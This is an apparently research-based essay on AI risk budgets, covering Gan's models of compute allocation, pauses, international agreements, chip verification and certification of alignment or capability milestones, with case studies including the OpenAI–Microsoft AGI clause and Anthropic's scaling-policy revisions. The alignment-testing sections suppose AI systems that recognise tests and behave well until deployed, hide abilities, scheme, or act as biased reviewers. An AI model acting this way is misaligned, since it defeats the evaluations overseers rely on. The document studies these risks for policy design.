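The actual risk depends on how the company complies. In one of Gan's simulations, the company develops AI at full speed until it reaches the ceiling in month 13, then slows just enough to stay there for about 17 months. It keeps both limits, but the chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent. With learn-then-replay, the company keeps the same limits at the same productivity, and the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent.

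Legislators could lower the ceiling until it guaranteed the total they wanted. For a 10 percent total over 30 months, the ceiling would have to be about 0.35 percent a month for the whole industry. By Gan's formulas, learn-then-replay could meet that ceiling only if safety research were at least 1.08 times as productive as the fitted value. Productivity of 0.69 times the fitted value would be enough to meet a 10 percent budget that capped the total directly, since learn-then-replay leaves only 8 percent risk at that level. A limit on delay is therefore easier to combine with a budget than with a ceiling that guarantees the same total. But a budget would require assessors to forecast the hazard rate for the whole takeoff, whereas a ceiling only requires them to estimate the present danger.

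### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

Regulators could also fix how companies divide their computing power. AI would then reach each capability level on the same date however productive safety research turned out to be, and only the risk would vary. A ceiling limits the risk but lets the date vary. If the company in Gan's simulation complies by slowing down, the delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity of safety research, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

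Gan compares this with the choice between prices and quantities that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974. A tax on pollution fixes what companies pay for each tonne but leaves the amount they emit uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman found that a cap works better when the damage from extra pollution rises more steeply than the cost of cutting it, and a tax in the opposite case.

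By the same reasoning, a government should keep its limit on risk fixed if a little more risk would be much worse than a little more delay. But the harm from delay may also rise suddenly, since a 13th month of delay could let a rival overtake even if the first 12 did not. A government that feared this most would keep its dates fixed.

Ending a risk budget involves the same choice between limiting delay and limiting risk, since a date fixes how long the budget lasts and a sound alignment result limits the danger that remains.

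Gan compares a ceiling with five fixed rules. The first, compute floors, reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which leaves 7.7 percent for capability research at the fitted productivity. The second, a safety floor, takes computing power only from customers. The third and fourth are two kinds of one-year pause, and the fifth makes researchers use an older AI model. Gan adjusts each rule so that it delays AI by at most 12 months, and rescales the danger so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.

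| Rule | Risk at half the fitted productivity | Risk at the fitted productivity | Risk at 1.5 times the fitted productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute floors | 40.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research | 40.0% | 20.2% | 9.5% |
| Safety floor, which causes no delay | 60.1% | 45.9% | 34.0% |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 66.8% | 62.7% | 58.3% |
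| Ceiling, with the company slowing down to comply | 95.8% | 64.5% | 14.9% |
| Older AI models for research | 81.4% | 68.2% | 54.7% |

Compute floors and the pause for safety research do well in all three columns because they make safety research happen early, before AI becomes very dangerous. The ceiling does badly at half the fitted productivity because the company spends extra months running highly dangerous AI and learns little in that time. If the regulator kept the original ceiling instead of loosening it to limit the delay, the risk would still be 82 percent, and the delay would be 25 months.

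That result depends partly on the rescaling. If AI's underlying danger stays the same and only the productivity of safety research falls, to half its fitted value, full speed carries a 94 percent risk. The original ceiling then lowers the risk to 88 percent, but the delay rises to 33 months.

If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent, because the company spends longer at every dangerous level. A one-year pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 percent, because the first AI is not very dangerous to keep running and the extra computing power lets the company pass through the later levels faster. This assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous, but people who worry about a rush after a pause expect that it would.

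A government could also reduce risk without delaying AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a rule under which customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, mostly early on, and the company uses that computing power for safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Rules that also slow capability research lower it by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of services.

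### Lower risk estimates and a slower takeoff

Gan's numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and many forecasters would consider a 75 percent risk far too high, so Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The two thresholds stayed at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because Gan lowered the ceiling along with the risk, to 0.0018 a month in the 5 percent case. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the thresholds would fall to about 0.35 and 0.46 under the same formulas. The limits are therefore considerably easier to keep if AI is less dangerous than the AI Futures Project thinks and the government doesn't lower the ceiling in response.

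If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59. In that case, learn-then-replay reduces five-year service value by 43 percent, because customers wait four years for service to resume.

The model also leaves out any danger after takeoff ends and assumes that assessors can measure the hazard rate accurately. Fixed rules are easier to check, but inspectors would still have to tell safety research from capability research, which can be hard when the same experiment serves both.

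### Companies that would rather race

Gan's main model assumes that companies follow the rules. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines how fast three companies would go if they chose for themselves. Each improves its chance of winning the market by going faster, but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds for the industry.

Without a common rule, the companies finish takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. If the delay can be no more than 12 months, the best common pace leaves a 47 percent risk. Safety research is fixed at 5 percent of computing power in these figures, so the companies can reduce the risk only by slowing down. They would not keep a voluntary pledge to follow the common pace, because each company would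 still gain by speeding up. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, agreed to a White House accord that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race.

### A rival that keeps going

The main model uses the 12-month cap on delay in place of the rival country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the rival, which starts six months behind and needs a year to catch up if the leader stops. If both countries race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 percent.

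Some rules backfire when a rival is racing. The ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent when Gan ignores the rival, but it raises the worldwide risk to 97 percent when the rival races. The leader slows down late in takeoff, so the rival nearly catches up and both countries run very dangerous AI at the same time. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly and reduce the worldwide risk to 41 percent, while a one-year pause for safety research reduces it to 29 percent.

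But these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes takeoff. If it lasts until both finish, the risk is 99 percent for the race, 94 percent with the leader's pause and 86 percent with the floors. Slowing down alone would then achieve little unless the rival also became safer.

A pause by both countries works better under the first assumption, leaving a risk of 27 percent after one year and 7 percent after two. But it gets harder to police as computing power grows. A rival that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that resumed after two years would need less than six. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so both countries would have to pay for closer monitoring.

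In Gan's example, after about 19 months, monitoring costs the two governments more than the agreement is worth to them. The agreement can last about 25 months if the rival matches the leader's safety research, or nearly 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan made up the values that the governments place on winning and surviving, so these durations do not forecast how long a treaty would last. However, the example gives negotiators a reason to slow the growth of computing power if they want a pause to last until somebody reaches an alignment milestone.

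### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A government can limit a technology without fixing either the dates or the risk in advance. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Some of that evidence comes from using the technology and some only from waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear. Nobody can undo the scaling, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping.

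The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is keener to scale up, because it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. If the company stops short of the cap, it must have a good reason, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society then does at least as well as if the regulator had been in control. No other policy can guarantee society more, since the company might know no more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the result to cases where people can make the technology safer over time.

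The speed limit is also provably the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. By contrast, new evidence can give legislators good reason to move an end date they chose years earlier. But the proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, and a new government might care less about the danger. The speed limit also maximises society's expected benefit rather than keeping the chance of catastrophe below a chosen figure, so a government with a 10 percent risk budget would still have to check that the speed limit kept the risk within that budget.

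## What reaching a milestone proves about the remaining danger

A budget that ends on a milestone can end too early if the certifier wrongly believes that somebody has reached the milestone, or if somebody has reached it but most of the danger remains. The first mistake is the main worry with an alignment result, because alignment is so hard to check. A capability level is easier to check, but AI may be more dangerous after reaching it than before. Either mistake is possible with an international agreement.

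### Passing tests of alignment

Suppose a certifier thinks an AI system is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 50 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, so the expected risk is 25.5 percent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, as in Bostrom's model of safety testing, but here nobody changes the system between tests.

A system with a 1 percent risk of failing each test passes three in a row 97 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent risk does so 12.5 percent of the time. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a system that has passed all three an 11 percent chance of being the dangerous kind (0.125 / (0.125 + 0.970)). Its expected risk is then about 6.6 percent (11 percent of 50 plus 89 percent of 1), falling to 2.6 percent after five passes.

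The certifier learns much more from a failure than from a pass. If the system passes four tests and fails one, the expected risk is 38 percent, because a system with a 1 percent risk would rarely fail.

This arithmetic works only if the tests have no shared blind spot. Suppose that one dangerous system in ten passes every test, perhaps because it can recognise a test and behaves well until its developers deploy it. More testing then helps much less:

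| Tests passed without a failure | Expected risk with no blind spot | Expected risk if one dangerous system in ten passes every test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 6.3% |

With the blind spot, no number of passes brings the expected risk below about 5.9 percent. After nine passes the expected risk rises slowly, because a system with a 1 percent risk would eventually fail a test, while one that evades every test would keep passing. If legislators required an expected risk below 5 percent, no number of passes would meet the requirement, although four would be enough if there were no blind spot.

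A different kind of test would help more than repeating the old ones. If researchers could catch half of the evasive systems by examining their internal workings, the expected risk after five ordinary passes would be 4.7 percent. Developers can also learn from the reasoning that models write out as they work, but newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Proving that a risk is very low takes many tests, even if no system can evade them. A system with a 1 percent risk of failing each test has a 5 percent chance of passing 298 in a row, and one with a 0.1 percent risk has the same chance of passing about 3,000. Nobody can run the most important test, which would be to give a system the power to cause a catastrophe and see what it does.

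### From the tested system to the next one

The evidence that led a certifier to approve one system may not justify approving its successors. Alignment training can improve a model's behaviour in the situations the training covers without changing it much elsewhere, and a stronger model will encounter more situations that the training didn't cover.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes the AI of mid-2026 as slightly misaligned but still easy to get useful work from, and expects that alignment may gradually get worse as AI approaches superintelligence. More capable systems will act more independently, scheme more coherently, and have options they never had in training. They may also draw stranger lessons from their training. Today's methods might still mostly work on AI at the level of top human experts, but Plan A would require stronger evidence before anyone went further. An alignment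 milestone should therefore specify the class of systems it covers, and each new class should require a new result.

In Gan's model, delay helps less if safety research carries over badly. A year of delay under compute floors lowers the chance of catastrophe by 59 percentage points if all of the knowledge keeps its value, but by 47 points if half of it goes out of date during takeoff. With the same loss, a one-year pause for safety research lowers the chance by 42 points instead of 55.

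An alignment result could also be an argument or a proof. Alexander hopes researchers will eventually replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that they can prove things about. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions describe the real system and whether the theorem rules out the behaviour they fear.

Experts can all miss the same flaw, just as tests can. Suppose each expert catches a flawed safety argument three times in four. Three experts who make independent mistakes would all miss the flaw only once in 64, but three who had learned the same mistaken assumption could all miss it once in four. AI reviewers might do worse if they were copies of one model, or if their goals favoured accepting the flawed argument. Plan A has AI systems from different companies and countries watch each other, which should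 help, but systems trained on similar data with similar methods may have similar faults.

Even a sound result lowers the hazard rate only at the companies that use it. Under the AI Futures Project's sample limit, three companies create a total risk of 42 percent over 18 months. If only one adopts a method that eliminates its own risk, the total is still 30 percent. The milestone should therefore require every frontier company to adopt the method. Even then, misuse would remain a danger, because an AI that reliably does what its developers intend could help them do something terrible.

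### What signing an agreement changes

When two governments sign an AI agreement, the systems already running in their data centres remain as dangerous as they were the day before. Signing the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, would only start the halt. A risk budget that ended at signing would exclude all later risk, even though the governments would have only just begun trying to reduce the danger.

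A pause still leaves the state risk of running existing AI, which depends on how capable that AI is. In Gan's single-company model, the state risk at the start of takeoff is about 0.0024 a month, so a year-long pause adds less than 3 percent to the total even if safety research achieves nothing. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, the state risk is about 0.6 a month. If the governments signed then and kept the AI running, the chance of catastrophe in the first month would be about 44 percent.

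Those figures assume a 75 percent risk at full speed. But even with a much lower risk, an agreement signed late would have to shut down the most dangerous systems as well as forbid stronger ones.

### Finding the hidden chips

A signed agreement does little unless each country can check that the other is complying. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this checking into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and, hardest of all, finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. Inspectors could cut the power to a known data centre as a last resort, and only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips.

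Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. One public survey of the largest data centres has located only 15 percent of them, although a search that included smaller sites would find more.

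Satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Those results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

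Smaller sites matter if the agreement sets a low limit on training runs, such as the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose. If each H100 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its maximum, a secret site could pass that limit quickly:

| Size of the site, in H100 chips | What an outside observer could see | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
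| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months |

Inspectors therefore could not prove that nobody had broken this limit. But a training run of that size is smaller than DeepSeek's for R1, so breaking the limit once would not create a superintelligence. The low limit gives inspectors a chance to catch a secret project before it becomes dangerous. That margin will shrink as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous AI needs.

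### What 98.5 percent means

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of AI chips, but how reassuring that is depends on whether the figure refers to the world's chips or only China's. *Introducing Plan A* applies it both to existing chips in general and to China's. If it refers to the world's chips, which number about 200 million in the project's scenario for 2029, inspectors could miss three million. The estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade assumes it has only about 500,000 chips. A project with six times as many would presumably need less time.

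Smuggling shows how large a hidden stock of chips could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's computing power and already more than the secret project has in Plan A.

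This does not refute the 98.5 percent figure. In the scenario, 660,000 chips would be only about 0.3 percent of the world's total by 2029, and China might declare many of them if it joined an agreement. Indictments and news investigations have also uncovered evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing chips. But the evidence of smuggling weakens Plan A's argument that customer records would lead inspectors to the chips outside the biggest data centres, because smugglers rely on false or incomplete records.

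Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also look for these chips by interviewing researchers and technicians, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring the black market. They doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand an attack by a national government, so inspectors could not simply rely on the location a chip reports.

### Catching a cheater in time

Finding a violation is only useful if the other country still has time to respond. In Gan's model of two rival countries, for example, an agreement requires inspectors to discover a secret project within a year. That is just soon enough at the start of the pause, when the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of pausing, growth in computing power has cut that time to 8.6 months. If the country starts cheating then and is caught ten months later, the inspectors have met their deadline,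 but the country has already overtaken its rival.

Monitoring can also deter cheating without proving that nobody is cheating. In Gan's example, at the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret project before it catches up to deter cheating, because both countries would lose a great deal if the agreement failed. The most monitoring that both governments would willingly pay for raises that chance to about 49 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, which costs more than either government thinks the agreement is worth.

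A clean inspection record is therefore fairly weak evidence of compliance. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other country is cheating. Inspectors, who would have a 32 percent chance of finding a secret project during the year if there were one, find nothing. The certifier's estimate should fall only to 7 percent.

### How long compliance lasts

An agreement that both countries are keeping today may still collapse. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months, but that result depends on one country being well behind. If the two have equal computing power and one is only six months behind in capability, the country behind can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither government would be willing to pay for even at the start.

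Very dangerous AI can make an agreement harder to keep. Gan's main example uses lower risks than the 80 percent chance of catastrophe that the same model gives for a race. With the model's own risks, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race that would probably kill everyone. The rival therefore wouldn't believe a threat to respond, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work. But monitoring becomes too expensive after about ten months, so the agreement can hold for only about four months. Neither the four months nor the 19 is a forecast, but the example shows that fear of a catastrophe doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last.

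A budget that ends when inspectors first confirm compliance leaves out the danger of a later collapse. Suppose an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse leads to a race with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of a collapse is 40 percent and the chance of a catastrophe is 32 percent. Safety research during the agreement should make the race less dangerous, but the budget would still leave out the remaining risk.

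### Reaching a capability level

Testers can usually prove that an AI system can do a task by having it do the task. Proving that it can't is harder, because the system might be hiding its ability or the testers might not know how to bring it out. If they missed an ability, a budget that ended at a capability level would run too long. Some milestones, however, depend on things nobody can observe directly, such as whether a company would rather fire all its software engineers than give up its AI.

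The larger problem is that AI may be at its most dangerous when it reaches the milestone. In Gan's model, the hazard rate under full-speed development rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of takeoff to 1.20 a month at the end. If it stayed there, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent. A budget that ends when AI surpasses the top human experts stops counting risk at the end of takeoff, when the hazard rate is this high.

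Gan's main results assume that the danger also ends once AI reaches the milestone, and the AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure rests on the same assumption. Gan suggests that this could happen if developers still had the new AI under control and used it to align its successors. That is possible, and Plan A depends on something similar. But reaching the capability level doesn't show that the AI is under control or that its help with safety research is any good.

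Gan's appendices include two versions of the model in which the danger continues after takeoff and declines as safety research goes on. In the first, a quarter of the total danger comes after takeoff. In the second, finished AI stays as dangerous to run as it was when takeoff ended, until further research makes it safer. As in the main comparison of rules, Gan limits the delay to a year and rescales the danger so that full speed has a 75 percent risk overall:

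| Rule | Cut in risk if danger stops after takeoff | Cut if a quarter of it comes later | Cut if finished AI stays dangerous to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute floors | 58.6 points | 60.3 points | 64.3 points |
| Pause for safety research | 54.8 points | 54.3 points | 55.5 points |
| Safety floor | 29.1 points | 30.2 points | 32.9 points |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 12.3 points | 11.2 points | 11.8 points |
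| Risk ceiling | 10.5 points | 19.8 points | 52.3 points |
| Older AI models for research | 6.8 points | 12.4 points | 29.8 points |

The risk ceiling improves the most if the danger continues after the milestone. It slows development late in takeoff, when AI is already very dangerous. That is a bad time to wait if the danger is about to end, but if the danger will continue, the extra safety research done during the wait also protects people afterward. So the assumption about what happens after the milestone affects which rule a regulator should choose before it.

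Because Gan keeps the total at 75 percent, the table does not show how much danger a budget could miss. Gan's formulas also give an answer without that scaling, if finished AI stays as dangerous to run and companies go back to spending 5 percent of their computing power on safety research:

| Path to the milestone | Risk counted by the milestone | Total risk, including afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
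| Full speed | 75% | More than 99.9% |
| Learn-then-replay, with safety research at 0.69 of the fitted productivity | 8% | 39% |
| Learn-then-replay, at the fitted productivity | 2% | 5% |

In the middle row, the company would meet a 10 percent budget that ended at the milestone, even though the total risk would be almost four times the cap. If it kept using 87.5 percent of its computing power for safety research after takeoff, the total would fall to about 21 percent, still twice the cap.

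A capability level has a further weakness as a milestone when two countries are developing AI, because one may reach it long before the other. In Gan's two-country model, a joint two-year pause leaves a 7 percent risk if the first country to finish takeoff also removes the danger from its rival's AI, for example by intervening to defend against it. If each country's danger continues until it finishes its own takeoff, the same pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

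Ending a risk budget at a capability level makes sense only if the systems that reach it reduce later danger. Legislators could write that condition into the milestone by requiring evidence that the systems are under control and that the hazard rate has fallen since they arrived. The certifier would then face the same difficulties as in certifying an alignment result.

### Closing the budget provisionally

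Since any of these milestones can mislead, legislators might let the certifier close the horizon provisionally. The limits on companies would end or loosen, but the horizon would reopen if the evidence changed, for example after a failed safety test or the discovery of an undeclared data centre. Similarly, governments could restore the UN sanctions on Iran if it broke its commitments.

In the testing example, five passes leave an expected risk of 2.6 percent. If the system then fails a sixth test, the expected risk rises to 31 percent, which would be a good reason to reopen the horizon. But the sixth test has to take place, so the regulator would need to keep its assessors and inspectors after closure, along with the power to shut systems down.

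The reopened budget should also count the risk that companies ran while it was closed. Suppose they had used 4 percent of a 10 percent budget when the certifier closed it. Two years later, assessors discover that the hazard rate has been 0.02 a year since the closure. The total risk is about 7.8 percent, and the companies have about 2.4 percent left. If the regulator gave them a fresh 10 percent, each mistaken closure would raise the cap.

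Provisional closure gives more protection the sooner somebody notices a mistaken approval. Suppose the certifier has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrongly approved system has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. If monitoring reveals a mistake after one year on average, and officials can then end the danger, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 17 percent. The overall risk is therefore about 1.7 percent. If the mistake takes three years on average to find, the overall risk is about 3.8 percent. If nobody can ever correct it, the risk eventually reaches 10 percent.

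Some steps would put companies and governments in that last position. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. In Plan A, humans eventually give AI the final say over nuclear weapons, and they might not be able to take it back from a system that turned out to be misaligned. Creating a superintelligence could be irreversible for the same reason. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may arrive through gradual advances and deployments rather than a single launch. If so, a regulator could reverse some early steps, though this would get harder as people came to depend on the systems.

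Legislators could allow reversible steps after a provisional closure and demand stronger evidence for irreversible ones. For example, they might let a company run more copies of a system inside a monitored data centre at an expected risk of 5 percent, but require less than 0.5 percent before it could publish the weights. The system in the testing example could never meet the second standard, however many tests it passed, because even the safer version has a 1 percent risk, so the company would have to make the system safer before publishing the weights.

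## Incentives to declare a milestone early or change its criteria

Tests can mislead an honest certifier, and a company that would profit from the end of a risk budget may not mind if they do. It can also declare a milestone before reaching it or press for easier criteria. People who want the limits to last have an incentive to make the criteria harder.

### When a false declaration pays

If a company gains G by falsely declaring a milestone early, and has a probability p of being caught and paying a penalty F, the false declaration is profitable on average when G is greater than p × F. For example, a company that could release a restricted system three months early, at a profit of $1 billion a month, would gain $3 billion. If regulators had a 30 percent chance of catching it, they would need a penalty above $10 billion to deter it. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025, allows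 at most $1 million per violation.

Even a $10 billion penalty would deter only a company that knew its declaration was false. A company that thought there was an even chance it had reached the milestone would expect to pay half as much, so it would still declare. To deter every company that was less than 90 percent sure, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion. This matters because people who declare a milestone too early will probably be overoptimistic more often than dishonest.

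Nobody can collect a penalty after an irreversible catastrophe. If a false declaration has a 20 percent chance of causing one before regulators discover that it was false, the regulators' chance of collecting the penalty falls from 30 to 24 percent, and the necessary penalty rises to $12.5 billion. A given penalty therefore deters less as false declarations get more dangerous. The company's owners would suffer in a catastrophe too, but companies in a race may take into account only part of the danger they create for everyone.

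Regulators could make companies deposit the penalty for a false declaration in advance, so that they could not escape it by going bankrupt. But the deposit would be no use after a catastrophe, so regulators need ways to stop a false declaration from taking effect.

### Repeating a test until the system passes

A company can also get a false pass without lying. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 percent of the systems that have not reached the milestone, and a company submits its system once a month. Over 12 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent.

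| Attempts | Chance of at least one false pass | Chance if each attempt must pass two independent tests | Error rate at which a single test would keep the chance to 5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 46.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 70.8% | 5.8% | 0.2% |

If the system fails for the same reason every time, extra attempts add less risk than the table shows. But the company will change the system between attempts. Once its engineers learn how the test works, they may fix only what it measures and leave the danger in place. Each attempt would then be more likely than the last to produce a false pass.

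The company could also run the test in private and submit the system only after it passed, so the certifier would never learn of the failures. Or it could go to 12 certifiers in the same month and publish the most favourable result. To prevent this, a single certifier should run the tests, publish every attempt and demand stronger evidence after each failure.

### OpenAI and Microsoft give up on a milestone

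For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on an AI milestone. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received the right to sell OpenAI's technology, but only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had built it. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the new technology. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the declaration came early, while Microsoft stood to gain if it came late or never.

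The charter's definition doesn't specify which work counts or how to measure it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the later attempts to make it more precise. According to a December 2024 news report, an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could check this threshold more easily than a claim about human work, but it measures money rather than capability. It also suited Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full.

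In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft took the final decision on declaring AGI away from OpenAI's board and required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, the companies said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the new terms ended the AGI clause.

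| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI shares its revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |

Both companies could afford excellent lawyers, and both had billions of dollars riding on a workable definition. They tried relying on one party's judgement, then reportedly a profit figure, then a panel, and finally settled on dates. Their experience is good evidence that a vague capability milestone is hard to keep when a lot of money depends on it. Microsoft said the new terms brought greater predictability, and EU legislators said much the same when they replaced a trigger with fixed dates.

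OpenAI never declared AGI, so the contract provides no example of an early declaration. The AGI milestone was also a commercial term, not a safety limit. If 2030 turns out to be the wrong year, one company will receive more money than it should have, and the two companies could allow for that when they negotiated the percentage and the cap.

Microsoft also had a strong reason to challenge a doubtful declaration. A risk budget would need somebody with a similar reason, and the public, which bears most of the risk, has no say unless a regulator represents it.

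### Flu researchers end their own pause

In one safety pause, the scientists who wanted to resume work also decided when the pause was over. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. After a public outcry, about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed the risks.

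Experts at a World Health Organization meeting that February recommended extending the pause beyond sixty days, and the researchers kept it going for about a year without a new end date. In January 2013 they announced in a letter that the pause was over. They argued that it had achieved its aims in some countries, and that researchers elsewhere, including in the United States, should wait until their governments had settled the rules.

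The pause began with an end date but ended on a loosely worded condition, and the researchers, who had a stake in the outcome, judged whether they had met it. But they waited about six times as long as they had promised, which a simple incentive model would not predict. They depended on governments for money and permission, and they were not in a race worth billions of dollars. AI companies would have more to gain from ending a pause early. The US government was not satisfied for long, and in October 2014 it began its own pause on funding such experiments.

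### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic has revised the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. Crossing a threshold obliges or encourages the company to add safeguards, so a company that wanted to save money would declare the crossing late. The same company would want to declare a milestone early if reaching it ended a risk budget. In both cases, the company gains if it can choose the criteria after seeing the results.

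The change log that Anthropic (2026) publishes gives the main revisions up to May 2026:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Split the threshold for automating AI research into two levels, and added one for helping state weapons programs |
| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard must stop |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
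| April 2026 | Specified what it means for AI to double the rate of progress |
| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for AI that helps to create new chemical or biological weapons |

The change of May 2025 looks the most convenient for Anthropic. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have corrected a standard that was never meant to cover such insiders, or it may have weakened one that the company was about to fail. Outsiders can't tell which from the log.

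On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the policy that set the threshold. The new threshold was AI that compressed two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

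Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the progress of AI, and said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. But Anthropic would have crossed a threshold of doubled productivity much sooner than one of doubled progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double overall progress at first, and perhaps ten times to sustain it.

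By July the baseline had changed as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. Progress must also be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's contribution. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, a year at double speed is equivalent to multiplying it by 81. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely.

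### METR's criticism

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to SiliconANGLE, the company added that it was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that Anthropic shared with METR. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

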